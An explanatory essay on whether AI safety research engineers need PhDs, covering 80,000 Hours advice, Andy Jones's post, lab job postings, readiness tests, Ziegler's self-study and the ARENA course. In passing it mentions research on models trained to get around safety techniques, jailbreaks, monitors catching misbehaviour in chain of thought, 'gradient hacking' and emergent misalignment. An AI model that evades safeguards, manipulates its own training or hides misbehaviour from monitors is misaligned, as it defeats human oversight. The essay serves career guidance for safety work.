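# Research engineers without PhDs in AI safety

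## Why would AI safety need engineers without PhDs?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through aims their makers did not intend. People do this work at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits, but for a long time there were very few of them. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risk to the survival of civilisation. A PhD is the usual way into research, but since 2018 several people in the field, along with 80,000 Hours, have argued that a strong software engineer can do core safety research without one.

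A PhD takes four to seven years. The student picks an unanswered question, works on it with little outside structure, and publishes the results. Much of what this teaches is research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah contrasts taste with technique. In machine learning, where programmers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand, technique means skill at training models, writing code and running programs across many computers at once. An engineer with some years in industry may already have plenty of technique, which is the basis of the argument for skipping the PhD.

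Job titles follow roughly the same divide. Organisations hire research scientists mainly to propose and direct research, and by custom hire people with PhDs for the role. Research engineers build and run a project's software and experiments, and often help design them. The two jobs overlap a lot. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Daniel Ziegler, then a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that maybe 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: implementing models, running experiments on them, tuning, and fixing bugs. The researcher also had to keep up with the literature and come up with new directions. 80,000 Hours prefers to sort people by what they do on a project, into research leads, who choose and direct the work, and research contributors, who carry it out.

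### From proofs to experiments

Safety work did not always need much software. In 2018, Catherine Olsson, then at the research group Google Brain, described the field to Wiblin and Harris. One of her examples was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with staff working on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent ought to choose. The systems that worried such researchers did not exist yet, so nobody could test them. Researchers could only reason about how the systems might behave and prove theorems about the properties a safe one would have. That takes mathematics and some philosophy, and someone who writes fast, reliable code has no special advantage.

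Empirical safety research, which runs experiments on existing AI models, is different. In November 2021, Andy Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* to explain why this kind of work had grown and what kind of people it lacked. Jones was an engineer at Anthropic, then a new AI company focused on safety.

Jones started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in May 2020 that could handle a far wider range of tasks than people had expected. GPT-3 itself might not be the threat, but it might already have some of the faults that would matter in later, stronger systems, and a fix that worked on GPT-3 might carry over to them. Jones claimed only that both ideas were plausible. If they hold, safety researchers can run experiments to find out what goes wrong instead of having to rely on predictions.

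An experiment on a real large model needs a lot of custom code. Jones estimated that these projects run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. Until about eighteen months before Jones wrote, few people in AI safety had learned to manage code on that scale, and Anthropic had trouble hiring people who could. Jones wrote that Anthropic would have liked more researchers too, but that a lack of great engineers was holding back its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

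With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering, so engineers take part in the experiment from the start and there is no natural point for a handover. Many engineers instead imagine that researchers write the fun prototypes and then hand them over for someone else to clean up. Jones thought this picture drove good engineers to apply for research jobs, where interviewers measured them on their weaker skills.

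Jones backed this up with four anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. Some of the purest engineers at Anthropic spent weeks watching learning curves, which plot how a model improves as it trains, and trying out variants of a model's architecture. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting an RPC protocol, which lets programs on different machines call one another. The new hire who had most excited the staff was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

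These anecdotes are weak evidence. Most come from inside one young company, which used the post to ask readers to send it any great engineers they knew. GPT-3's author list shows that engineers can lead research on large models, but GPT-3 was not a safety project, so it is unclear whether safety research works the same way. The four anecdotes also leave out who had a PhD. Jones's argument is about skill, and the only two hard requirements Jones named were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. The conclusion about degrees is an inference from the absence of a PhD from the requirements.

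This history is also slightly too simple, because OpenAI's safety team was already running experiments in 2017, three years before GPT-3. In one that Ziegler described to Wiblin and Harris, people watched pairs of clips of a simple one-legged simulated robot and picked the better attempt at a backflip. The system learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code, from a few hundred of these choices. But Ziegler called these toy tasks, and large models did increase the amount of software around an experiment. In another podcast interview, a few months before Jones's post, Olah said the new models were so unwieldy that much of the usual infrastructure stopped working, and that anyone who wanted to do safety research on them probably had to build special tools first.

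That other interview is also the source of a 10% figure that later career advice repeated. Olah was describing two vacancies at Anthropic, which then had 17 people and was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster. One was for what the company called a systems researcher, who would work out how to split a huge model across many processors so that it runs efficiently. Olah said it was easy to imagine that this person could raise Anthropic's efficiency by at least 10%, which would be like giving millions of dollars to an organisation focused on safety. The other was for an engineer to keep the cluster running, which researchers were doing themselves because there was no specialist. Olah thought that hire would quite likely improve uptime and reliability by more than 10%.

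Olah cited no measurement for either number and was advertising jobs at the time. Still, the arithmetic is reasonable, since a tenth of tens of millions of dollars is at least a million a year, more than the $222,000 that 80,000 Hours gives as the median pay of a San Francisco Bay Area software engineer in 2020.

### The advocates before and after Jones

The advice had already been shifting for some years. 80,000 Hours, which at one stage described a machine learning PhD as the usual first step towards safety research, published a career review of such PhDs in June 2017. In November 2018 it released the interview with Olsson and Ziegler, along with a guide by Olsson for engineers who wanted to follow them. Neither had finished a doctorate. Olsson found the work in computational neuroscience at New York University solitary and slow, left after three years, and joined OpenAI as a software engineer.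 Ziegler went on leave from a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and got the OpenAI job after about six weeks of preparation.

Ziegler left his PhD because he wanted to work on AI safety but had no research agenda of his own, and he expected to spend a good part of the PhD looking for one. As a research engineer, he could compare the existing groups, decide whose approach seemed most promising, and help with that. On OpenAI's team, he took over implementation work from two researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which left them more time for conceptual work.

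Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that only some safety questions in 2018 were ready for engineers, because researchers already agreed on what the problem was and which tools to use. For instance, someone who could code and read papers could make progress on adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Other questions were so open that adding software engineers would not help.

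In *Software engineering*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) reported a shortage of software engineers at the cutting edge of safety research. Experts had told him to expect engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years. He wrote that moving into a safety engineering role without machine learning experience now looked easier than 80,000 Hours had previously thought. When he announced the review, he listed as a myth the belief that engineers need a machine learning background to work on AI safety. He was therefore rejecting the need for any prior training in the subject, not only for a PhD.

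The review is not independent support for Jones. Hilton thanked Jones for help with it, repeated Jones's rule of thumb that anyone able to add a feature to a major machine learning library could probably apply directly, and cited Olah's 10%. Jones and Olah, two of the main people making the public case in 2022, worked at the same company. Hilton added an objection that Jones had left out. Engineers who make AI experiments run better may speed up AI development in general, and so add to the danger they came to reduce. He was unsure which projects to avoid for this reason, and the experts he asked did not expect most non-safety work to do harm.

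### Chris Olah's case

Olah's career goes further than anything Jones or Hilton proposed, because he came to lead research without a degree. According to 80,000 Hours, he dropped out of university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won $100,000 over two years from the Thiel Fellowship, which funded people under 20 to work on their own projects. He spent the first year or so on 3D printers. Then Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, drew him into machine learning and treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah began giving talks to research groups, and one at Google led to an internship at Google Brain, then a group of about 30 people. He interned for two years before becoming a full-time employee. Later he led the OpenAI team that studied what happens inside neural networks, and he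 left to help start Anthropic.

Olah has no PhD, but he got much of what one provides: years of paid time, a mentor, and experienced colleagues who were generous with their time. He was offered a PhD place after spending a week on an email to the researcher Yoshua Bengio, but turned it down. He found research training elsewhere, so his case is weak evidence that such training is unnecessary. He also says the field was easier to enter because it was small and growing fast.

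Olah says almost everyone who writes to him asking whether to go to university should go, because working alone takes self-discipline that people often lack. To judge whether someone could do without university, he asks whether they have already finished a large personal project without anyone making them do it, and whether they can afford to support themselves. He also describes two drawbacks that he underrated at the time. Almost all US work visas require an undergraduate degree, so he depends on an unusual one for "extraordinary ability", and he missed out on the friendships that students make.

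He is more relaxed about the PhD. He thinks newcomers should compare specific research groups by how much they would learn in each. They would often learn more in the university group, since it can offer more mentoring than the industry job.

Olah thinks others can copy some smaller things he did. He advises combining skills that rarely go together. He was neither the best illustrator nor the best machine learning researcher, but for a while he may have been the best at drawing machine learning ideas. He also recommends sending very few cold emails and reading the recipient's papers first. To improve technique, he suggests programming alongside someone who is good at it. Research taste is harder to build, because a researcher may have to finish a whole project before learning whether the idea was any good. To get feedback sooner, he suggests listing possible problems and asking a mentor to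 score each from one to ten.

### How far the claim reaches

The claim that AI safety needs engineers without PhDs is about research contributors in empirical work. 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply for these roles immediately, even without a machine learning background, though it said that one helps. For theoretical research, where it said there are fewer contributor jobs, it looked for people who could have entered a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The vast majority of research leads have a PhD. 80,000 Hours also thought that lead roles probably do more good in general. Ziegler made a similar point in 2018, saying that his team would have struggled to replace an engineer and probably struggled more to replace someone with their own research agenda.

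The claim also does not apply to every programmer. One reader asked Jones how engineers could be scarce when most people at effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area and Boston, which attract many people interested in AI safety, seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many of them did not know about the need, that they tended to lack experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" engineers. Many people already wanted to do this work in 2021. Around the time of Jones's reply, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, received 500 applications for 30 places in a machine learning training programme and turned away many people it considered promising.

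## How do engineer and scientist jobs differ, and where does a PhD still count?

Anthropic and OpenAI each now advertise a single alignment job for both engineers and scientists. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intended.) Google DeepMind still posts two jobs, though the heads of its safety team say they think of them as one role. None of the three companies requires a PhD for engineers, but OpenAI's alignment team comes fairly close to requiring one.

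### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from early 2026, gives a good idea of the daily work. In one sample project, the new hire trains a language model to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques and then measures how well it succeeds. In another, the hire tests AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the right answer. Some projects are closer to ordinary software work, such as building tools that measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) or scripts that write test questions in bulk. Anthropic expects the same person to contribute ideas, figures and text to research papers.

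Anthropic requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience", but the same posting lists formal education credentials among the things candidates need not have. Both can be true only because experience can replace the degree. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026, version from 30 June) states more clearly that any equivalent mix of education, training and experience will do. But Anthropic also looks for some experience of empirical AI research, which an engineer who has never worked on a research project lacks, whatever degree they hold.

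According to Anthropic's November 2026 careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the technical staff have PhDs, and many employees never went to college. Engineers are authors on all the company's papers, often first authors. The July 2025 version of the page, *Join the team making AI safe*, adds that engineers and researchers share one title, Member of Technical Staff, but Anthropic interviews them differently. It found that candidates were clearly split between those strong in engineering and those strong in research, and it tells engineers to apply as engineers because they will do better in those interviews.

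Anthropic's figure of about half with PhDs covers all technical staff, not only safety researchers, and it may not be a new count, since the company gave the same figure in 2025. Half is still a lot for a company that does not require a PhD. Either the degree teaches something Anthropic wants, or the people it wants tend to have one already. First authorship is good evidence that engineers do real research there, but it does not show who chose the research questions.

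OpenAI similarly describes a job in which one person covers the whole experiment. In its November 2026 posting *Researcher, Alignment*, a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" takes a vague question about how a model behaves, forms a hypothesis, builds a test, runs it and decides what the evidence supports.

OpenAI, though, asks for a PhD or equivalent experience in research, which is stricter than Anthropic's education line. An engineer with several years in industry can reasonably claim the equivalent of a bachelor's degree in computer science, but the equivalent of a PhD takes years of research, which most software engineers have not done. OpenAI lists this among the traits of people who "might thrive" in the job, so it is probably not a strict filter.

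Job listings from other OpenAI safety teams don't mention a degree. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, from September 2026, requires no prior safety experience and lists strength in research engineering as a qualification. *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, from August, is for a team that studies whether monitors can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That team wants people who have trained, evaluated or debugged large models themselves. An engineer whom the alignment team would turn down for lack of research might therefore have a better chance on one of these teams.

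### The argument about Google DeepMind

DeepMind used to have a reputation for caring more about credentials than its rivals did. In an online exchange, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said that, as he understood it, DeepMind did not hire people without PhDs as research scientists and restricted its research engineers more than other places did. The exchange took place after November 2021, since one participant quotes *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, and probably before Google Brain and DeepMind merged in April 2023, since another participant treats them as separate.

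Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind and now leads its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team, replied that the part about scientists was basically true, although the formal rule allowed equivalent practical experience. Shah disagreed about engineers and could name two in safety who were leading research projects at the time. Shah thought people with PhDs led more often because they were usually better at it, and expected the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and any team that assigned roles purely on ability.

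Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind, knew research engineers there whose job title had made it difficult for them to lead projects. Barnes also knew of someone without a PhD who had left Google Brain partly because it was restrictive, and then led a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Barnes's own bad experiences at DeepMind were ostensibly about not having a PhD, though Barnes acknowledged that a lack of research ability could also explain them. Richard Ngo pointed out that DeepMind could let some engineers lead and still restrict engineers more than other organizations did. OpenAI did not officially separate engineer and scientist jobs, while DeepMind had two career ladders with different expectations. Shah still thought the main cause was that scientists had more experience, and that giving the same people a single job title would produce much the same result.

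Both sides argued from a few cases. Shah's two engineers show that DeepMind had no outright ban, but Shlegeris had claimed only that it was more restrictive. In Ngo's account, DeepMind expected different things of engineers from the start. If that meant engineers led less often, they also got less practice at leading, and DeepMind partly created the gap in experience that Shah pointed to. Anthropic, which uses a single title, comes closest to a test of Shah's prediction, but it publishes who writes its papers, not who leads its projects.

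In a February 2025 hiring call, Google DeepMind said that it did not expect research engineers or software engineers to have a PhD, and that research scientists did not need one if they could show comparable research skill. This is close to the old formal rule, which Shah had earlier conceded meant little in practice. The call does not show how many scientists without PhDs were hired.

The team planned to hire mostly engineers at first and then a more even mix later in the year. Engineers were useful partly because Shah wanted the team to pursue "roofshots" rather than bet on breakthroughs. Roofshots are fairly obvious pieces of work where the main difficulty is seeing that they are needed and doing them well. Most team members could choose their own projects if they convinced Shah that the work would help and found enough colleagues to join in. That arrangement doesn't formally favour scientists,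 though someone who has spent years defending research ideas may find it easier to convince Shah.

The next change came in July 2026, when Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they think of the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. Some of the jobs depend more on engineering skill and do not need an experienced researcher. Researchers, however, still have to be fairly skilled engineers. The team lets candidates use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, in its engineering interviews.

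Google's formal job listings still separate engineers from scientists. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 23 July, is for engineers, and Google mentions separate openings for research scientists. Engineers need a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software or machine learning. The 2025 call asked scientists for a PhD or comparable research skill, which is much harder for an engineer to show. Yet the engineer's duties include researching new alignment methods and finding out what AI systems are "thinking", which would suit a scientist just as well. The informal title also doesn't settle Ngo's point about separate career ladders, since Google could still promote people with the same title by different standards.

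| Posting | Degree | Main experience sought | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Significant engineering, some empirical AI research, some familiarity with safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience | Strong engineering, especially on large machine learning systems | $295,000–$500,000 |
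| OpenAI, agent safety | None named | Research engineering, machine learning engineering or similar | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, monitorability | None named | Hands-on work with large models | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | Three years in software or machine learning, and work with research teams | None given |

The salaries show no obvious premium for a PhD. At OpenAI, the agent safety job has the highest starting figure, and its listing mentions no degree. This is only weak evidence, because the salary ranges are wide and overlap a lot.

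### Research and production

At frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, some safety staff try out new ideas, while others build safety measures into the models the companies release. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, described these as distinct roles. It based this on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

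Production work is difficult because a safety measure must not make the model worse at other things, such as coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Shah told Wiblin that a company has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. Changing the model to better meet one constraint can unexpectedly make it worse on others. A researcher testing an idea on an experimental model can ignore most of these constraints.

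MATS Research found that production work requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to build, and that nobody can study the work properly from outside a frontier company. The companies tend to fill these jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems and the standards for released code. A PhD therefore probably matters least in production, but these jobs are also hard to get from outside. An engineer could join one of these companies in an ordinary job and try to transfer, but might speed up AI development in the meantime, a risk Hilton raised in 2022.

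The division is less strict in the 2026 job postings. DeepMind's research engineers are supposed to develop methods for controlling AI systems and put those methods into production. OpenAI's agent safety team wants people to run experiments and get the resulting fixes into large training runs. Both companies advertised these jobs to outsiders. MATS Research's account of frontier companies draws on the impressions of only some of its 23 interviewees, because others came from think tanks, nonprofits and government. The work may also be shifting, as Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice.

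### Is a PhD worth the time?

80,000 Hours calls a PhD "practically the default" for someone who wants to lead research. But it also says that research contributors can become leads without one, and that the boundary between the two roles is increasingly blurry at some large labs. Most leads have PhDs, but this is weaker evidence that the degree matters than it seems, because people who enjoy choosing research questions are more likely to do a PhD, and some of them might have become leads anyway.

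80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years, but an engineer may need extra time to get in. It suggests that applicants to a top-20 machine learning programme need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting the papers and references can take a year or two as a research assistant. An engineer who already has them could start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033, while one who has neither would more likely finish between 2032 and 2035.

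Those dates matter if AI is about to take over much of the research. 80,000 Hours argued that AI timelines, or estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, should hardly affect the choice. It thought such AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s, but that how well a path suits someone usually matters more than a delay. It also argued that great uncertainty about the date reduces the expected loss from waiting. A student can also do useful research during the PhD, and can drop out if the timeline starts to look shorter.

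Forecasts from November 2026 give more reason to doubt this argument. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

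A rough calculation shows how much the value of a PhD depends on when AI automates research. Suppose two people start in autumn 2027, one in a safety engineering job and the other in a five-year PhD. Assume that the student's research is worth half as much per year as the engineer's work, and that human research stops mattering once AI automates it. If that happens in 2040, the engineer contributes 13 years of work. The student contributes the equivalent of two and a half years by 2032 and has eight years left, each of which must be worth about 30% more than one of the engineer's years for their total contributions to match. If automation comes in 2034, each of the student's two remaining years must be worth more than twice as much as one of the engineer's. If it comes before the student graduates, the student never catches up.

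If Erdil's median date is correct, 80,000 Hours is probably right that fit matters more than delay. A 30% gain is plausible for someone who would make a good research lead but a poor engineer. The argument mostly fails on the AI Futures Project's date, because the option to drop out of a PhD is little help if the warning comes before the PhD starts, and a better job in 2032 is worth very little if AI is already doing the research.

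PhD research can be useful in itself, which is the part of the argument that holds for either automation date. In the calculation, the student falls behind only because their work is assumed to be worth half as much. 80,000 Hours thinks that with a good mentor and topic, the student's work could be at least as good as what they would do elsewhere. In that case, they would lose nothing by doing the PhD, even if automation comes in 2028. For someone who expects short timelines, the relevant comparison is therefore between the safety work they could do in the first year of a particular PhD and the work they could do in a job they can actually get.

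## Which skills are asked for, and how do engineers acquire them?

Employers in AI safety have usually been vague about how skilled an engineer has to be. Olsson was more specific about the kinds of skill involved, telling Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that machine learning work takes ordinary software engineering, the ability to implement machine learning algorithms, a sense of which research directions are promising, and theory.

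Between 2018 and 2022, people at Google Brain, Anthropic and DeepMind each offered a rough test that engineers could use to decide whether to apply. The tests mainly covered software engineering and implementation, and none covered the ability to pick a good research question, which employers now say they want.

### Three tests of readiness

Olsson's 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, used as its benchmark whether an engineer could pass a Google software engineering interview, which mainly tests general programming. Olsson also looked for a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety and, usually, willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some safety teams at the time hired engineers who met only these requirements. Others also wanted machine learning skills, which Olsson thought a good engineer could learn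 in a few months.

Jones's test in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* was whether someone could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library, such as PyTorch, or fix a serious bug in one. Researchers use these libraries to build and train neural networks. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which the library's maintainers review and accept or reject. To get a substantial one accepted, an engineer has to navigate a large body of code written by strangers and change it without breaking anything else. Jones liked the test because it closely resembled the daily work of Anthropic's engineers.

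That was half of what Jones asked people in person. The other half was about their thoughts on AI and the future, and they passed if they gave a nuanced, well-thought-out answer.

In May 2022, DeepMind told aspiring research engineers that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its aims and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Reproducing a paper means writing the code from the published description and running the experiments until the results match. This tests whether someone can turn mathematics into a working experiment and tolerate the debugging. DeepMind's standard for software engineers was closer to Jones's. They needed experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases, but no machine learning.

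DeepMind also tested how candidates thought about safety. An interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training process would "gradient hack", or manipulate that training. The question had no correct answer, and candidates could ask what the term meant. DeepMind wanted to see how they dealt with a confusing question and did not expect them to have read hundreds of papers on alignment.

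One reader objected that Jones never defined a "great" engineer, and that people can be great without being able to contribute to a machine learning library at short notice. Jones replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because several engineers in AI safety had seriously tried to define great software engineering and had focused on details at the expense of the whole. They were looking for tacit skills, which are hard to specify, and Jones thought the pull request test described those skills best.

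This explains why there was no definition, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't tell whether they would pass. Jones's test is hypothetical, so people have to judge themselves and may do it badly. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he felt underconfident until he had job offers from both OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another of Jones's readers pointed out that even thinking of a worthwhile change requires extensive knowledge of the library, and suggested that safety engineers publish a difficult toy problem or two instead. That would have been a better test because people could try the problems themselves.

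The three tests are rules of thumb from people who hired or worked with engineers, and none came with data on how well those who passed did afterwards. Jones and DeepMind promised at most an interview to engineers who passed. 80,000 Hours still gives both their tests as ways for engineers to judge their fit.

### Olsson's guide and Ziegler's six weeks

Debugging machine learning is unlike debugging ordinary software, so Olsson's guide suggests first reading two engineers' accounts of it, as a quick check before committing more time. The next step is to learn the basics through an online course, for a few hours a week. Someone with a full-time job might be able to do this at work, for example by asking their manager for a day a week to try machine learning on an existing project.

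The next and main step is to spend at least 200 hours implementing and debugging known algorithms. The engineer picks a subfield that matters to a particular employer, reads a few dozen of the subfield's main papers, and rebuilds a few of the algorithms they rely on. The work doesn't need to be original at this stage, or even about safety, since well-established algorithms are probably better to learn from. At eight hours a week, 200 hours takes about six months.

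Olsson advises engineers to contact the team at the start of this stage, send their study plan to people who do the job, and ask whether it would prepare them for it. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that these people will often say half of the plan is unnecessary. The people Olsson most often saw fail had wanted to "get good at ML" in general, read a great deal, and ended up unprepared for any particular job. A goal such as getting a certain algorithm to play Atari games is better than "learn reinforcement learning", because engineers can easily tell whether they have reached it.

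The last step is to apply and say which of the organisation's research areas interest them. Engineers who can't get a safety job can take a related one and move into safety later. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

Ziegler's preparation is the guide's worked example. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer who knew only basic machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ziegler and a housemate then studied the subject full-time for about six weeks.

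They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. Six ordinary working weeks are 240 hours, and in some weeks they worked 12-hour days, so reading and discussion took up at most a quarter of their time. They spent most of the rest writing and fixing code.

They implemented a handful of algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. They stopped work on some once the code more or less worked, but kept improving one, PPO, until it came close to the performance of OpenAI Baselines, a public set of reference implementations. They tried each algorithm on easy tasks first, then on harder ones such as the Atari game Breakout.

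When an algorithm partly worked, they looked for bugs before adjusting its settings. They reread the code and tracked measurements that would look odd if something was broken. One was entropy, a measure of how varied the system's choices are. In their version of PPO, entropy kept collapsing even though the algorithm included a bonus for keeping choices varied. They turned the bonus up as far as it would go and nothing changed, so it couldn't be having any effect. It took them a week to find the cause, which was a function in the TensorFlow library that failed to pass the training signal back through one of its inputs.

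Even after they fixed their bugs, their PPO scored well below the reference version. They compared the two and found small differences in how each prepared the game's images, such as converting them to grey and combining several frames, and these mattered more than the bugs had. Olsson had a similar experience, and learned more from reading other people's code line by line than from papers, which often leave out the tricks that make a method work.

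By the end, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into running code, which was much of what OpenAI's interview tested. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had got through his interviews with a shaky grasp of some of the basics, and later he wished he had spent a little more time on them.

### Who can copy this?

Six weeks is a misleading figure for most people. Ziegler and Olsson both studied computer science at MIT, and both had begun PhDs. Ziegler's two weeks at Stanford can't have taught him much, but the university had admitted him to a machine learning PhD when he had almost no experience in the field. He had done strong undergraduate research in another area, proving mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Olsson's three years of doctoral research included a lot of statistics. Their cases show that people with this kind of training can skip the rest of a PhD,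 but they are weak evidence about what a self-taught web developer could do.

Both acknowledged that they had been lucky. Olsson happened to leave New York University just as OpenAI needed software engineers. Ziegler was able to spend a couple of months on the attempt, had a housemate to do it with, and could ask the head of the team what to study. When Wiblin asked whether others could move as fast, Ziegler said that few had tried and that he expected it to take somewhat longer.

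Olsson nevertheless guessed that most software developers could make a similar move, and thought the main obstacle was finding time to retrain. This was admittedly speculative, and Ziegler already knew of a couple of good software engineers who had done trials on OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too painful to continue. Jones more cautiously estimated that retraining would take a few months of full-time study for engineers who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability, and a longer, less predictable time for everyone else. Jones had planned a second post on how to reach the required standard, but found the subject much harder to write about than expected.

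### What employers ask for now

Ziegler had to write machine learning code himself in his OpenAI interview. Google DeepMind's safety team now allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. They mostly care how productive someone will be with strong agents. The team doesn't use leetcode, the timed programming puzzles that many software engineers practise for months. Olsson's benchmark, a Google interview, no longer describes how this team interviews.

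This is one team's policy, so candidates elsewhere should ask about the rules before they prepare. But it does show a problem with the older tests, whose times of "a few weeks' work" and "a few hundred hours" assumed that people wrote code by hand. An agent can write much of the code for a reproduction, so finishing one in 300 hours is much weaker evidence of an engineer's skill than it was in 2022.

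Employers told MATS Research in late 2025 that they needed people who could navigate large production codebases, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and write code to suit how long it has to last. In 2018, Olsson described good research code as quick to write, easy to read, and less thoroughly tested than production code. An engineer now has to know when such code is good enough and when other people will have to build on it.

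Another skill is judging code written by AI. According to MATS Research, experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the code as it is and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. The interviewees also wanted research taste, which for them included keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do first without constant guidance. They still saw a need for the technical training that machine learning bootcamps provide.

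Applicants also have to show these skills to people who have never worked with them. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of 38 heads of organisations working on AI risk. The respondents strongly emphasised working in public, for example by writing posts and comments or sharing projects, including things built with AI. This work gives employers evidence that a person is capable, proactive and reasonable. Several respondents recommended startups as a place to get engineering experience and learn to move fast.

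Barnes doesn't say how many respondents made each point, and the survey covered policy and operations jobs as well as research. Several respondents said that a short course or fellowship could give talented people enough background in AI to be hired, but they excluded technical research roles. The profiles employers found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Engineers, whom Jones had called the bottleneck in 2021, were not on the list.

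### What a training course teaches

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a four-to-five-week course in London for about 30 people at a time, so engineers no longer have to assemble their own course from a list of papers, as Ziegler did. It covers travel, housing and food but doesn't pay a stipend. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They take a coding assessment and an interview.

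The course that ran in October and November 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks and PyTorch. In the second week, participants built a small GPT-2-style language model and studied how to find out what happens inside such models. The third week covered reinforcement learning, including its use in training language models from human feedback. In the fourth, participants built tests of how AI models and agents behave, and were introduced to AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. They spent the final week on a small research project or on reproducing a paper and, if they could, extending it. On most days early in the course, they worked through exercises in pairs.

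ARENA participants still implement PPO and DQN, two of the algorithms Ziegler practised on, but they have a week for all of reinforcement learning. Much of the rest is new, including five sets of exercises on alignment science added in early 2026, each meant to take a day or two. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that probe other models for problems. The materials are online for people who want to study alone.

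ARENA reported that participants in the May–June 2026 course became more confident that they could build a PPO agent, with their average rating rising from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10. They estimated that learning everything alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. These are self-ratings, with no comparison group. One participant said the course was not that much faster than self-study, and that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

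It is harder to say whether the course gets engineers hired. Six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six had secured them before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended. The participants were also not mostly engineers. Twelve had a PhD or were working on one, and only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, compared with seven of 29 on the previous course.

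The course also barely covers the tools candidates now need in interviews. The advertised syllabus for October 2026 still mentioned using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to speed up learning, though GPT-4 was by then more than three years old. When ARENA asked the previous group what to add, working with coding agents was among the most common requests.

### Which of the older advice still works?

Ziegler's way of debugging is probably the most durable part. His broken PPO implementation ran without crashing, and the only sign of trouble was an odd measurement. An engineer who supervises a coding agent has the same problem when an experiment runs smoothly but doesn't test what it is supposed to test. Raising a setting to an absurd value to see whether anything changes is a good check whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Olsson's check was whether a model could at least memorise its training data.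 Engineers still need practice at this, though they can now run more experiments in 200 hours because they type less of the code.

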